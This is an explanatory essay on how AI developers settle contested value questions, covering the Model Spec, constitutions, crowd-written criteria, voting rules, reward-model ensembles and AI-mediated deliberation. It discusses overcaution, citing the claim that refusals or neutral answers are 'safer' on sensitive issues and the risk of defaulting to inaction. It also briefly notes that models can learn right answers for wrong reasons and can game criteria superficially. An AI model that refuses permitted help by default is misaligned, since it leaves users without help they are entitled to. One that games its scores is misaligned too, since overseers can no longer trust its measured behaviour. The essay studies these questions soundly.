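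OpenAI takes a side on some contested cases in its Model Spec. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and OpenAI counts insisting that the user justify the business ethically as a violation. Some raters would probably welcome the ethical questions, and others would find them preachy. OpenAI settles the question for all users on the principle that the model should assume good intentions and respect intellectual freedom.

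Some defaults exist mainly to make the model predictable. If a user asks for code, the model could explain it in detail or just supply something that runs. Either is fine for most people, but a developer whose product depends on the model needs to know which to expect. Neither choice does harm, and a written default easily settles it. More is at stake in the rule that the model should default to inaction when two root principles conflict, because doing nothing can be the worse choice when a user is in danger.

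*Claude's new constitution* similarly describes Anthropic's constitution as the final authority, with which any other training or instruction should be consistent in both letter and spirit. Fortune (2025) reported more specific instructions for political questions. Claude should use neutral terms, avoid persuasive rhetoric and not volunteer political opinions. It should also be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a position so well that its supporters would take the description for their own.

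In Anthropic's November 2025 evaluation of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. These scores depend on Anthropic's idea of neutrality, which is open to dispute. People who think one side of a debate is plainly right may see equal treatment of both sides as a failure.

### Asking the public about the Model Spec

OpenAI has tried to find out whether its principles match what the public wants. For *Collective alignment* (2025), researchers recruited about 1,000 people who could read English, in 19 countries, with roughly a third in the United States. The participants did not read the Model Spec. Each saw five to 20 prompts on subjects where the best response is a matter of opinion, ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. A model wrote three of the answers to represent different realistic opinions, and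 GPT-4o wrote the fourth.

The researchers then gave the Model Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same answers according to the document. People agreed with this Model Spec Ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

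Agreement with a ranker is different from agreement among people. Suppose the 80% is an average over individual choices between two answers. Three very different populations would produce it:

| How people vote | How the ranker votes | Two people agree | Near-unanimous comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 20 on every comparison | Always with the majority | 68% | None |
| Unanimous on 60%, evenly split on 40% | With everyone on the unanimous ones | 80% | 60% |
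| Unanimous on every comparison | Against everyone on 20% | 100% | All |

If people agree with the ranker 80% of the time on average, pairs of people must agree with each other at least 68% of the time on average, but the share of near-unanimous comparisons could be anything from zero to 100%. If every comparison splits people 80 to 20, the same people might be in the minority each time. A fifth of the public could then disagree with the Model Spec on every prompt without lowering the average.

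The figure may not measure support for the document either. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it applied the Spec. That training could let the model match people's rankings without relying much on the rules. To measure the document's contribution, researchers could have the same model rank the answers with no Spec, or with a Spec containing different rules.

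### Which proposals OpenAI accepted

The researchers tried two ways of finding changes that would bring the Model Spec closer to the participants' views. In one, a reasoning model studied the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether the ranker then matched people more often. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a reasoning model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that people would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated approach missed this preference. But a person could not read every response if the survey grew much larger.

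One change OpenAI adopted concerned political persuasion. As OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) shows, the old text allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text allows content for a broad or unspecified audience on the same condition, and adds that this applies to any topic, politician or party. The change clarifies a principle OpenAI already held. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the September 2025 edition included several improvements based on public input.

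OpenAI did not adopt two proposals that many participants supported. One was to have the model write more political content tailored to particular audiences, but the company considered the risk of large-scale individualized political targeting too high. The other was to allow erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed with this in principle but postponed it until the company had done more research and product work on safeguards.

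The proposals also conflicted with rules at the top of the hierarchy. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the ban on targeted political manipulation and the restrictions on erotica among the platform rules of the February 2025 edition, then the highest level. OpenAI had stated that public input was less likely to change rules at that level. The public could therefore help clarify a rule more easily than overturn one. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) notes that the company still largely decided fundamental values.

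OpenAI had a good reason not to treat the rankings as binding, because participants judged single answers and had no reason to think about mass persuasion or children's safety. But a company can make the same argument about almost any result it dislikes. It would be fairer to explain the risks to the participants and ask them again. If most still wanted tailored political content, OpenAI could refuse it anyway, but it could no longer attribute their view to a lack of context. The researchers did not take their final proposals back to the participants.

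The survey also did little to resolve disagreements within the public, because OpenAI concentrated on preferences the participants shared. OpenAI kept the existing text where they were divided.

### Criteria written by the crowd

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) later used the same participants' responses to study the reasons behind their choices. After ranking the four answers, each participant saw six criteria for a good or bad answer and rated them from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). Participants could also write and rate their own criteria, which no one else saw. Language models then removed entries that were unclear, irrelevant or contradictory, such as a demand to both be neutral and take one side, leaving about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

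The researchers released two versions of the result. CoVal-full keeps all the usable criteria, about 15 per prompt, even when they conflict. For CoVal-core, language models and human reviewers reworded the criteria to make them all positive, merged duplicates, and kept up to four highly rated ones that seemed compatible.

An answer's CoVal-core score is the fraction of these criteria that it meets. In CoVal-full, each criterion that the answer meets contributes

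average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

to a total, which the researchers divide by the highest total possible for that prompt. A criterion that 16 people rate 6 on average contributes 12, and one that a single participant writes and rates 8 contributes 8. One person's idea can therefore count for two thirds as much as a criterion that 16 people considered.

The criteria can conflict, as they do for the prompt "would universal basic income help the us economy?" One criterion with a positive average rating is that the response should give arguments on both sides so that users can reach their own conclusion. Another is that it should give the positives and negatives so that it can reach its own conclusion. A third is that it should stay neutral unless there is overwhelming evidence either way. If the evidence were overwhelming, no response could meet all three.

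CoVal-core resolves the conflict by calling for thorough pros and cons and leaving the conclusion to the user, and it drops the exception for overwhelming evidence. It also calls for a discussion of how a subsistence-level basic income could preserve the incentive to work. That idea seems to come from a criterion in CoVal-full whose informal wording suggests that one participant wrote it. If so, no one else had rated it before it became part of the common standard.

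Even four selected criteria can conflict. In one case, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One core criterion calls for a neutral tone without personal opinions, and another calls for affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. GPT-5's chat version got credit for both, although its reply left a blank for the family's own beliefs and never directly affirmed that the two kinds of relationship are morally equal. A different judge could easily have marked the second criterion as unmet.

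### Predicting one person and predicting a crowd

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on 140 of the prompts. For each one, they took the answer the crowd had liked best and had a language model rewrite it in two ways, once to meet more of the criteria and once to make it generally clearer and more helpful. Then 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones ranked the three versions.

When two answers had different scores, a rater preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. This held for both CoVal-full and CoVal-core, and for both old and new participants. The scores agreed more often with the crowd's combined ranking, which averages the positions that all raters gave each answer. CoVal-full put 75% of pairs in the same order as the crowd, and CoVal-core 76%.

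The two results are compatible because the crowd was divided. A score can follow the crowd's ranking closely while a large minority prefers something else. Suppose raters split 70 to 30 on every pair and the score picks the majority's answer 75% of the time. The score would then match a single rater's choice in 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30, or 60%, of cases. Even a score that always picked the majority's answer would match only 70% of choices. Two raters would agree 58% of the time, well below the 72% for TL;DR summaries. Real splits vary from pair to pair, and close votes were likely here because all three answers were versions of the same popular one.

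On the four original answers, CoVal-full matched the crowd's order on 61% of pairs and CoVal-core on 58%, even though participants wrote their criteria right after reading those answers. The Model Spec Ranker's 80% comes from rankings in the same study. The two measures may not be fully comparable, but they suggest that GPT-5 Thinking predicted people's choices better than their own stated criteria did. People may leave out some of what influences their choices, such as an answer's length or tone, or the scoring formula may weight their criteria badly.

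CoVal is therefore more useful for examining a decision than for making one. Another core criterion for the parent's request is that the model should urge parents to express unconditional love. If someone objects to this criterion, researchers can remove it and see whether the ranking of models changes, which they could not do with only a vote. Hitzig and colleagues warn against treating a high score as a measure of quality, since training a model to maximize it could produce long answers that satisfy each criterion superficially.

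### What publishing the principles achieves

OpenAI similarly argues that publishing its Model Spec lets people tell whether a behavior they dislike is a mistake or a policy and, if it is a policy, criticize the specific wording. The company also argues that more intelligent models will still need such documents, because intelligence can replace detailed rules in mathematics, where there are right answers, but does not determine how to trade one value against another.

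OpenAI's staff report that they could often reach real consensus once they had written down a trade-off precisely. This suggests that some comparisons are contested only because the question is vague. But employees of one company have more in common than members of the public do, and they have to agree on a text. Their consensus is weak evidence that a religious parent in Kenya and a secular one in the Netherlands would accept the same wording.

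Publishing principles also helps only to the extent that models follow them, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow its published text. Training can lag behind a new edition, and no set of examples covers every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. For example, if all the careful answers were formal, it can learn to prefer formal answers instead of careful ones. This can happen with any set of comparisons, including one made from a written rule.

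### Who writes and who interprets

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, dozens of employees have contributed text, and representatives of several departments approve the final version. Anthropic's document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), has two lead authors. It also lists several Claude models as authors, so the values earlier models picked up in training may have influenced the principles for later ones.

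In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi objects that the constitution does not establish who is in charge of changing it or who must approve a change, though he thinks it is too early to make changes difficult. According to a critique described in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the sources and ranking of Anthropic's more specific guidelines are also unclear, as is how loyalty to Anthropic would affect Claude's answers to researchers who criticize the company or to users comparing Claude with a competitor. The critics still consider publishing the constitution a step in the right direction.

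These objections concern who has the authority to choose, and they also apply to voting. Someone has to select the raters, the prompts and the rule for combining votes, usually with less explanation. Written principles at least make some of those choices visible, but that doesn't make a company's choice legitimate to people who had no part in it.

Interpretation is a harder problem because better procedures for writing the rules would not remove it. OpenAI's example is a statement that the model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. Different readings of that sentence lead to different rankings of the same answers, and the results also depend on which model does the ranking. The values a model inherits from its early training can therefore still affect the rankings through how it interprets the rules.

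Two models covered by the same document can also behave differently. When the parent asked for help talking about being gay, GPT-5's thinking version offered the words "I love you no matter what" and a set of short scripts, while the chat version offered neither. Both replies may comply with the Model Spec, in which case the document leaves this choice open.

OpenAI compares its document to a written constitution that needs case law, and its worked examples serve as precedents. Researchers could measure how much the text leaves to interpretation by having several models and several panels of people apply it to the same contested pairs. If nearly all of them chose the same answer for a pair, the text would have settled the choice, even if many of them disliked the result. A rule against assuming a grieving user's religion would probably lead nearly all of them to reject a reply that opens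 with a prayer. It would help less in choosing between a secular message of sympathy and a question about what the user finds comforting, because neither assumes a religion.

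## Deciding contested cases by abstaining, voting or personal choice

When no written rule determines the reply, a developer can have the model abstain, follow the majority, reproduce the range of opinion or do what the user asks. The developer can also consult the public again, either to let people deliberate or to ask them a different question.

These approaches can lead to different replies to the same message. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, use the example of a user who says she is a Christian girl considering an abortion and asks what she should do. Suppose nearly everyone would reject a reply that insulted her or gave her false medical information, and that three replies remain:

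- Options: the model explains her medical and legal options and leaves the decision to her.
- Mentor: the model encourages her to talk to an older person she trusts, perhaps at her church.
- Decline: the model says it can't advise her and refers her to a doctor.

Suppose also that 45% of people rank these replies Options, Mentor, Decline; 35% rank them Mentor, Decline, Options; and 20% rank them Decline, Options, Mentor. No reply wins 95% of the votes against another, so all three are undominated.

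### Acting only on shared judgments

The philosophical case for relying on shared judgments is that agreement among careful people is evidence that they are right, and disagreement is a reason for doubt. John Rawls developed this idea in 1951 in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, where he looked for a reasonable way to decide between competing interests. He started from the judgments of "competent judges", who need only normal intelligence, knowledge of the facts, a willingness to reconsider and the ability to imagine other people's interests as their own. Rawls did not define competence by a judge's opinions, because he wanted to use the judges' agreement as evidence for moral principles, and choosing judges who already accept those principles would be circular. A developer who drops raters because they disagree with the majority makes a similar mistake.

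Rawls counts only some of a competent judge's opinions as considered judgments. The judge must have nothing to gain or fear from the decision, must have looked into the facts and heard all sides, and must feel certain. The case must involve a real conflict of interests, and the judge must not reach the verdict by consciously applying a moral theory. The judgment must also be stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places decide similar cases the same way. If a third of them decide one way, a third the opposite way and the rest do not know, Rawls discards all of those judgments. He then looks for principles that would reproduce the remaining judgments case by case.

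Rawls's approach resembles training a reward model on near-unanimous comparisons, but it sets much stricter standards for who judges and how. A rater who spends two minutes on a stranger's prompt has not heard all sides. Competent judges could therefore reach a stable judgment on a comparison that splits the public 80 to 20, and fail to reach one on a comparison where 95% of the public agrees.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a related rule for a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and it would act where those wishes agree. Where they would still diverge, it should keep acceptable options open instead of choosing between them. Unlike the judgments Rawls relies on, which people have actually made, these wishes are hypothetical, so no panel can record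 them. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists as one of the proposal's main problems that human values may not converge. It adds that Yudkowsky considered the 2004 text obsolete almost as soon as it came out.

In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel discussed a more political version of the idea for AI, based on the "overlapping consensus" in Rawls's later work. People with different religions and philosophies can support the same principle for different reasons, as many do with human rights. A model that acts on such a principle does not impose one group's worldview on another.

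But a model that receives a message can't avoid responding, and people disagree about refusals and neutral answers too. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people from 75 countries talk with 21 language models and score the replies from 1 to 100. Refusals scored significantly lower, as did replies with phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions," though by less. These features and the replies' formatting together explained only 6% of the variation in scores, so many people may not have minded a refusal. Neutral wording can also conceal a choice. A model that lists the arguments on both sides of abortion still has to decide which arguments to include and whether to write "fetus" or "unborn child".

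The rule also contradicts itself when people are split over whether a model should decline. If the model may act only on near-unanimous judgments, it may not decline either. A defender could reply that declining needs less justification because it leaves the user free to look elsewhere. This is a good reason to decline when every other reply risks serious harm and the user has someone else to ask, but a poor one when the user is in danger and has nobody else to turn to. In both cases, deciding whether to abstain requires a judgment about risk that not everyone shares.

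### Following the majority

Majority rule settles any choice between two answers unless the vote is tied. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that it is the only rule for two options that counts all voters equally, favors neither option and lets a single changed vote break a tie. It also disappoints the fewest people. On a pair that splits 65 to 35, choosing the majority's answer disappoints 35% of people instead of 65%.

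With more than two answers, there may be no majority to follow. In Kirk and colleagues' US sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being a participant's favorite when shown with three others chosen at random. Its chance of being the favorite among all 21 models could only be lower.

Of the replies about abortion, 65% of the example population prefer Options to Mentor, 80% prefer Mentor to Decline, and 55% prefer Decline to Options. Whichever reply the model gives, a majority would prefer a different one. If the developer compares two replies and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins.

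Voting rules can break this cycle, but different rules can pick different winners. The Borda score, or average vote share, puts Mentor first with 57.5%, ahead of Options with 55% and Decline with 37.5%. The Schulze method overrides the narrowest of the three majorities, the one for Decline over Options, and so puts Options first. Under ideal conditions, Bradley–Terry training on full vote shares ranks answers by their Borda scores, so a developer could favor Mentor without having chosen a voting rule.

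If only first choices counted, Options would win with 45%. But if the developer included two nearly identical versions of Options and its supporters split 23% to 22% between them, Mentor would win with 35%. This matters for language models because their candidate answers are often near-copies of one another.

Cycles may be rare in practice, but majorities routinely outvote minorities, and the vote shares don't show whether the same people lose every time.

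Kirk and colleagues simulated what happens when a panel chooses one model for everyone. They repeatedly drew panels from representative US and UK samples, let each panel pick the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited other people. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a worse model. In the US sample, panels of 100 men chose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by panels of 100 drawn from everyone. Panels of 100 white people chose models that suited the population slightly better on average but suited people who were not white less well.

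Defenders of majority rule can reply that democracies have the same problem and deal with it by not letting a majority vote away certain rights. A model could follow the majority on how long its answers should be but not on whether to mock a minority's religion. This protects minorities when people agree about which rights minorities have, but it helps less with abortion, where people disagree about whose rights are at stake.

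### Representing the split

A developer can avoid choosing one winner by training several models that reflect different views. Halpern and colleagues propose doing this with an ensemble, a set of reward functions whose weights add up to 1. Each one ranks the answers in its own way. For any pair of answers, let p be the share of people who prefer A to B, and let q be the total weight of the reward functions that score A above B. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

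average of (q − p)² ≤ ε

where the average covers prompts as often as they arise and pairs of answers sampled from the starting model. If ε is 0.01, the typical error is 10 percentage points.

For the abortion example, an ensemble could use three reward functions, each ranking the replies as one of the three groups does, with weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. The first and last rank Options above Mentor, and their weights total 0.65, the share of people who prefer Options. The weights also match the shares of people for the other two pairs of replies, so the ensemble represents a cycle that no single set of scores could.

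An ensemble does not need a reward function for every person. Suppose a developer could draw k people at random and copy each person's ranking of all answers. On any pair, the share of this sample that prefers A would have a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is never more than 1/(4k). The expected average squared error would therefore also be at most 1/(4k), and at least one possible sample must have an error no larger than this expected value. So some ensemble of about 1/(4ε) reward functions is always ε-pairwise calibrated. Halpern and colleagues write this bound as O(1/ε), meaning that the required number grows at most in proportion to 1/ε. However large the population is, a typical error of 10 points requires at most 25 reward functions, and an error of 5 points requires at most 100.

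The proof shows that such an ensemble exists but doesn't give developers a way to find it, because they see votes on only some pairs, not anyone's complete ranking. Halpern and colleagues also prove that, unless P = NP (which most computer scientists doubt), no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble, even for a single prompt with all the vote shares known.

They therefore use an approximate method that builds the ensemble in stages. They train the first reward model on the vote shares and each later model on the errors that remain. The earlier models stay fixed while a new one is trained, and the algorithm then recalculates all the weights. Suppose the first model ranks Options above Mentor. Alone, it implies that 100% of people prefer Options when only 65% do, an error of 35 points. This error pushes the second model toward ranking Mentor higher. If the second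 model does so, weights of 0.65 and 0.35 remove the error on this pair, but those weights also have to work for every other pair.

The researchers tested ensembles of up to eight models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, TL;DR and PersonalLLM, a dataset whose preferences come from models instead of people. On new prompts, two to four models were enough to get a lower error than any single deterministic reward model could achieve. The improvement tapered off at around six models. A deterministic model predicts that everyone prefers the same response in a pair, so it is off by at least 35 percentage points when preferences split 65 to 35.

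This benchmark is easier to beat than it may seem, because a single Bradley–Terry model can also predict that 65% of people will prefer Options. But if training strongly favors high scores, the language model will still give the higher-scoring reply almost every time. An ensemble avoids this by training a separate language model on each reward function. Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to use the resulting models:

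- Balanced: the system collects an answer from every model and either shows several of them or merges them into one.
- Steerable: the system uses the model that best fits a preference the user has stated.
- Distributional: the system picks a model at random, with probabilities equal to the weights.

Random selection works well for creative writing, where if half of all people prefer one of two poems, half of the users can get it. For medical advice, random selection works badly. If 30% of raters believe that antibiotics cure colds, a well-calibrated ensemble will give that answer to about 30% of the users who ask.

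Halpern and colleagues partly address this by proving that developers can remove reward functions that deviate too far from the population, with a limited loss of calibration. But the guarantee is weak where people are divided. Suppose even the best reward function disagrees with a random person on 25% of comparisons, and the ensemble's typical error is 5 points. One version of the theorem then guarantees only that functions that disagree with people more than 95% of the time make up at most half the total weight.

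Matching every pair also does not ensure that the ensemble matches people's first choices. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if all six rankings were equally common. An ensemble with all six rankings would be perfectly calibrated, but choosing a member at random would give B to a third of users even though no one ranks it first.

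Halpern and colleagues make an exception for highly contested or sensitive issues, where they think a neutral answer or even a refusal is often safer. They also warn that too many refusals make a system less useful and that seemingly neutral answers can still be biased. The exception could cover many conflicts of values, which would leave pairwise calibration mainly to handle differences in taste.

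### Letting the user decide

For most differences of taste, the developer could let users say what they want. Users also know things about their own situation that a rater cannot, such as whether religion comforts them when they are grieving. Kirk and colleagues found that people who asked nearly the same question still preferred different replies. One group, whose members had all asked whether God exists, included seven religious and seven nonreligious people.

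Guessing these preferences from a user's background would be risky. Halpern and colleagues point out that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that models told to adopt a particular group's viewpoint often give inconsistent or stereotyped answers. People also differ in how much they want a model to share their values. Kirk and colleagues' participants rated the importance of shared values at 54 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, with wide variation, compared with averages between 86 and 89 for accuracy, fluency and helpfulness.

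What users want can be bad for them or for other people. Kirk and colleagues give the example of people who want a chatbot to seem human despite evidence that this can be harmful. Klingefjord and colleagues worry that a model that faithfully helps one party win votes may develop extremely persuasive campaigns. Rival parties then have reason to do the same, even if everyone would be better off without such campaigns. Personalization can also reinforce a user's existing opinions, which is one reason Halpern and colleagues keep their ensembles small.

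Supporters of personal choice therefore usually accept limits on it. Developers such as OpenAI set most of these limits, and companies that build products on a model can add their own. The law restricts both the developers and these companies.

Harm to others, or harm that the user cannot foresee, is a better reason to restrict a user's choice than near-unanimous judgments alone. If 96% of people dislike being insulted by a chatbot, a user who enjoys it still does them no harm. But people disagree about what counts as harm, and a company that earns more when users keep coming back has a financial reason to set loose limits. If the company publishes its limits and lets outsiders challenge them, users have somewhat less need to trust its motives.

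### Asking people to deliberate

Votes may also change when people hear each other's reasons. Researchers on the TL;DR project, for instance, agreed much more often after discussing a comparison. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a language model could help groups agree on political questions.

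Groups of four or five people in the United Kingdom each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A language model wrote 16 possible consensus statements from these opinions, and a reward model predicted how much each person would agree with each statement. The researchers then combined the predictions with a formula from welfare economics:

W = [(1/n) × Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

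Here uᵢ is person i's predicted agreement, n is the number of people, and α sets how much extra weight the formula gives to the least satisfied people. A separate formula applies at α = 1. W is the average when α = 0 and approaches the lowest value in the group as α grows. For example, if one statement would get ratings of 7, 7, 7 and 1 and another would get four 5s, the first ranks higher at α = 0 and the second ranks higher when α is large enough. In the experiments, the choice of formula made no reliable difference.

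Group members initially disagreed on about half of the questions. In 40.8% of those cases, at least one of the model's statements got some degree of agreement from every member. The groups were too small for this to show near-unanimity in the wider population. When the researchers secretly withheld some members' opinions from the model, those members rated the resulting statement about half a point lower on a seven-point scale than the others did. Agreement therefore depended partly on whose opinions the model received.

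People can also accept a statement that contradicts their position. In one group that discussed whether to lower speed limits, one of the three people whose opinions the model used favored lowering them. The statement called the current limits appropriate but recommended stricter enforcement and more education about pollution and fuel efficiency. It included some of that person's reasons but rejected their conclusion.

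In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) followed this up with a system called the Habermas Machine. Participants could criticize the statement that won the first vote, and the system then wrote new versions. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, although the mediators were not professionals. In one set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side of the issue rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When people read each other's opinions without a mediator, agreement did not change.

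Views moved toward the majority somewhat more often than toward the minority. The majority may have had better arguments, or people may have given in to social pressure. People who saw more statements favoring the majority were not more likely to move toward it, which is some evidence against simple pressure. Minority opinions also had a weight of 36% in the revised statements, although minorities made up 29% of the groups on average.

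In a separate experiment with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51% after discussion. A majority vote could have gone the other way if it had been held before the discussion. Views on Brexit did not change. The participants heard no expert testimony and the system did not check facts, so people could have converged on a mistake.

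Developers would also have to make sure the mediator treats people equally. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* explains that the Habermas Machine chooses statements by simulating an election in which the reward model predicts each person's vote. If the model predicts less accurately for people who write in nonstandard English, those people have less influence even though every vote counts equally. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation, but participants in these experiments never spoke to each other directly.

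### Asking about values instead of answers

Changing the question can also produce more agreement. Klingefjord and colleagues asked 500 people, chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation, what a chatbot should consider when it responds to a difficult message. Each participant chose a message about abortion, one from a parent whose son refuses to do homework, or one about the weapons used in the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

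GPT-4 interviewed each participant and asked what lay behind any slogans. It then summarized each answer on a "values card", a short list of what that person would pay attention to. For the abortion message, the considerations included whether the model could encourage the user to make her own choice without imposing an agenda, and whether it could help her find people with more wisdom and life experience.

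Next, GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers linked the two values in a "moral graph". They ranked the values with PageRank, a method from web search that also counts indirect support. If people consider A wiser than B and D wiser than A, the votes for A over B also raise D's rank.

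The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 links. The researchers report leaving about 4% of the conflicts between values unresolved and finding only one small cycle. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the same trial, counted 71 possible links with enough votes to assess and dropped only two because participants disagreed about the direction. About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process.

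Ranking values this way may also give more influence to people with relevant experience. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among participants who had considered or had an abortion. It rose to the top of the PageRank ranking as the researchers added votes, but fell slightly in a simple count. This result covers only one value for one message, so it isn't strong evidence.

Much of the agreement could have come from the stories. GPT-4 was instructed to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. A stricter test would show other participants an equally convincing story about the opposite change. The values may also be too general to guide a model. Participants endorsed values written for other messages about as often as those written for the message they had chosen (38.3% and 38.2% of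 the time). The researchers think this suggests that the values apply broadly, but it could also mean that the values suit almost any conversation.

Supporters can reply that a list of considerations is more specific than a word such as "freedom", and that developers can check whether a reply follows it. But the participants judged values rather than replies. The Meaning Alignment Institute expects satisfaction to fall once the graph has consequences that some people dislike. Klingefjord and colleagues also accept that some conflicts may have no solution both sides would consider wiser. For those, they suggest separate models or a vote.

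### One request under each rule

The user who asks about an abortion could get a different reply under each approach.

| Approach | Likely reply | What the reply depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Act only on shared judgments | Decline, or a neutral form of Options | Whether declining counts as taking no side |
| Follow the majority | Options or Mentor | The voting rule |
| Represent the split | All three replies, or one at random | Whether the exception for sensitive issues applies |
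| Let the user decide | The one she asks for | Who sets the limits |
| Deliberate or ask about values | Possibly a new reply | Who takes part and how they are asked |

Under random selection, she would have a 45% chance of getting Options, 35% of getting Mentor and 20% of getting Decline. A friend in the same position who sent the same message would probably get a different reply. That difference would be hard to justify to either of them, so the exception for sensitive issues makes sense here. But the exception leads back to a neutral answer or a refusal, and 80% of the example population prefer Mentor to Decline.

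Personal choice seems to suit the case because the decision affects the user more than it affects any rater. But she has not said which kind of reply she wants. She may have mentioned that she is Christian because she wants religious advice or because she fears how her church will react, and the model could ask her which. The word "girl" may also mean that she is a minor, in which case the law may limit what she can decide alone.

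A rule that lets users decide unless they would harm someone else does not settle the matter either. People who consider a fetus a person will say that abortion harms someone else, and others will disagree. The developer would have to take a position on this before applying the rule.

The moral graph suggests a fourth reply. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, participants thought it wiser to help a person explore their confusion than to tell them to follow their intuition. They also preferred helping people find mentors or explore their options to giving them a list of viewpoints. The model could therefore ask the user what she is unsure about, offer to explain her options and help her think of someone she trusts. If at least 95% of people preferred this reply to each of the other three, it would be the only undominated one, which would close the gap. The researchers did not test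 this, and some people who believe that abortion is wrong might still object to any reply that helps her consider it.
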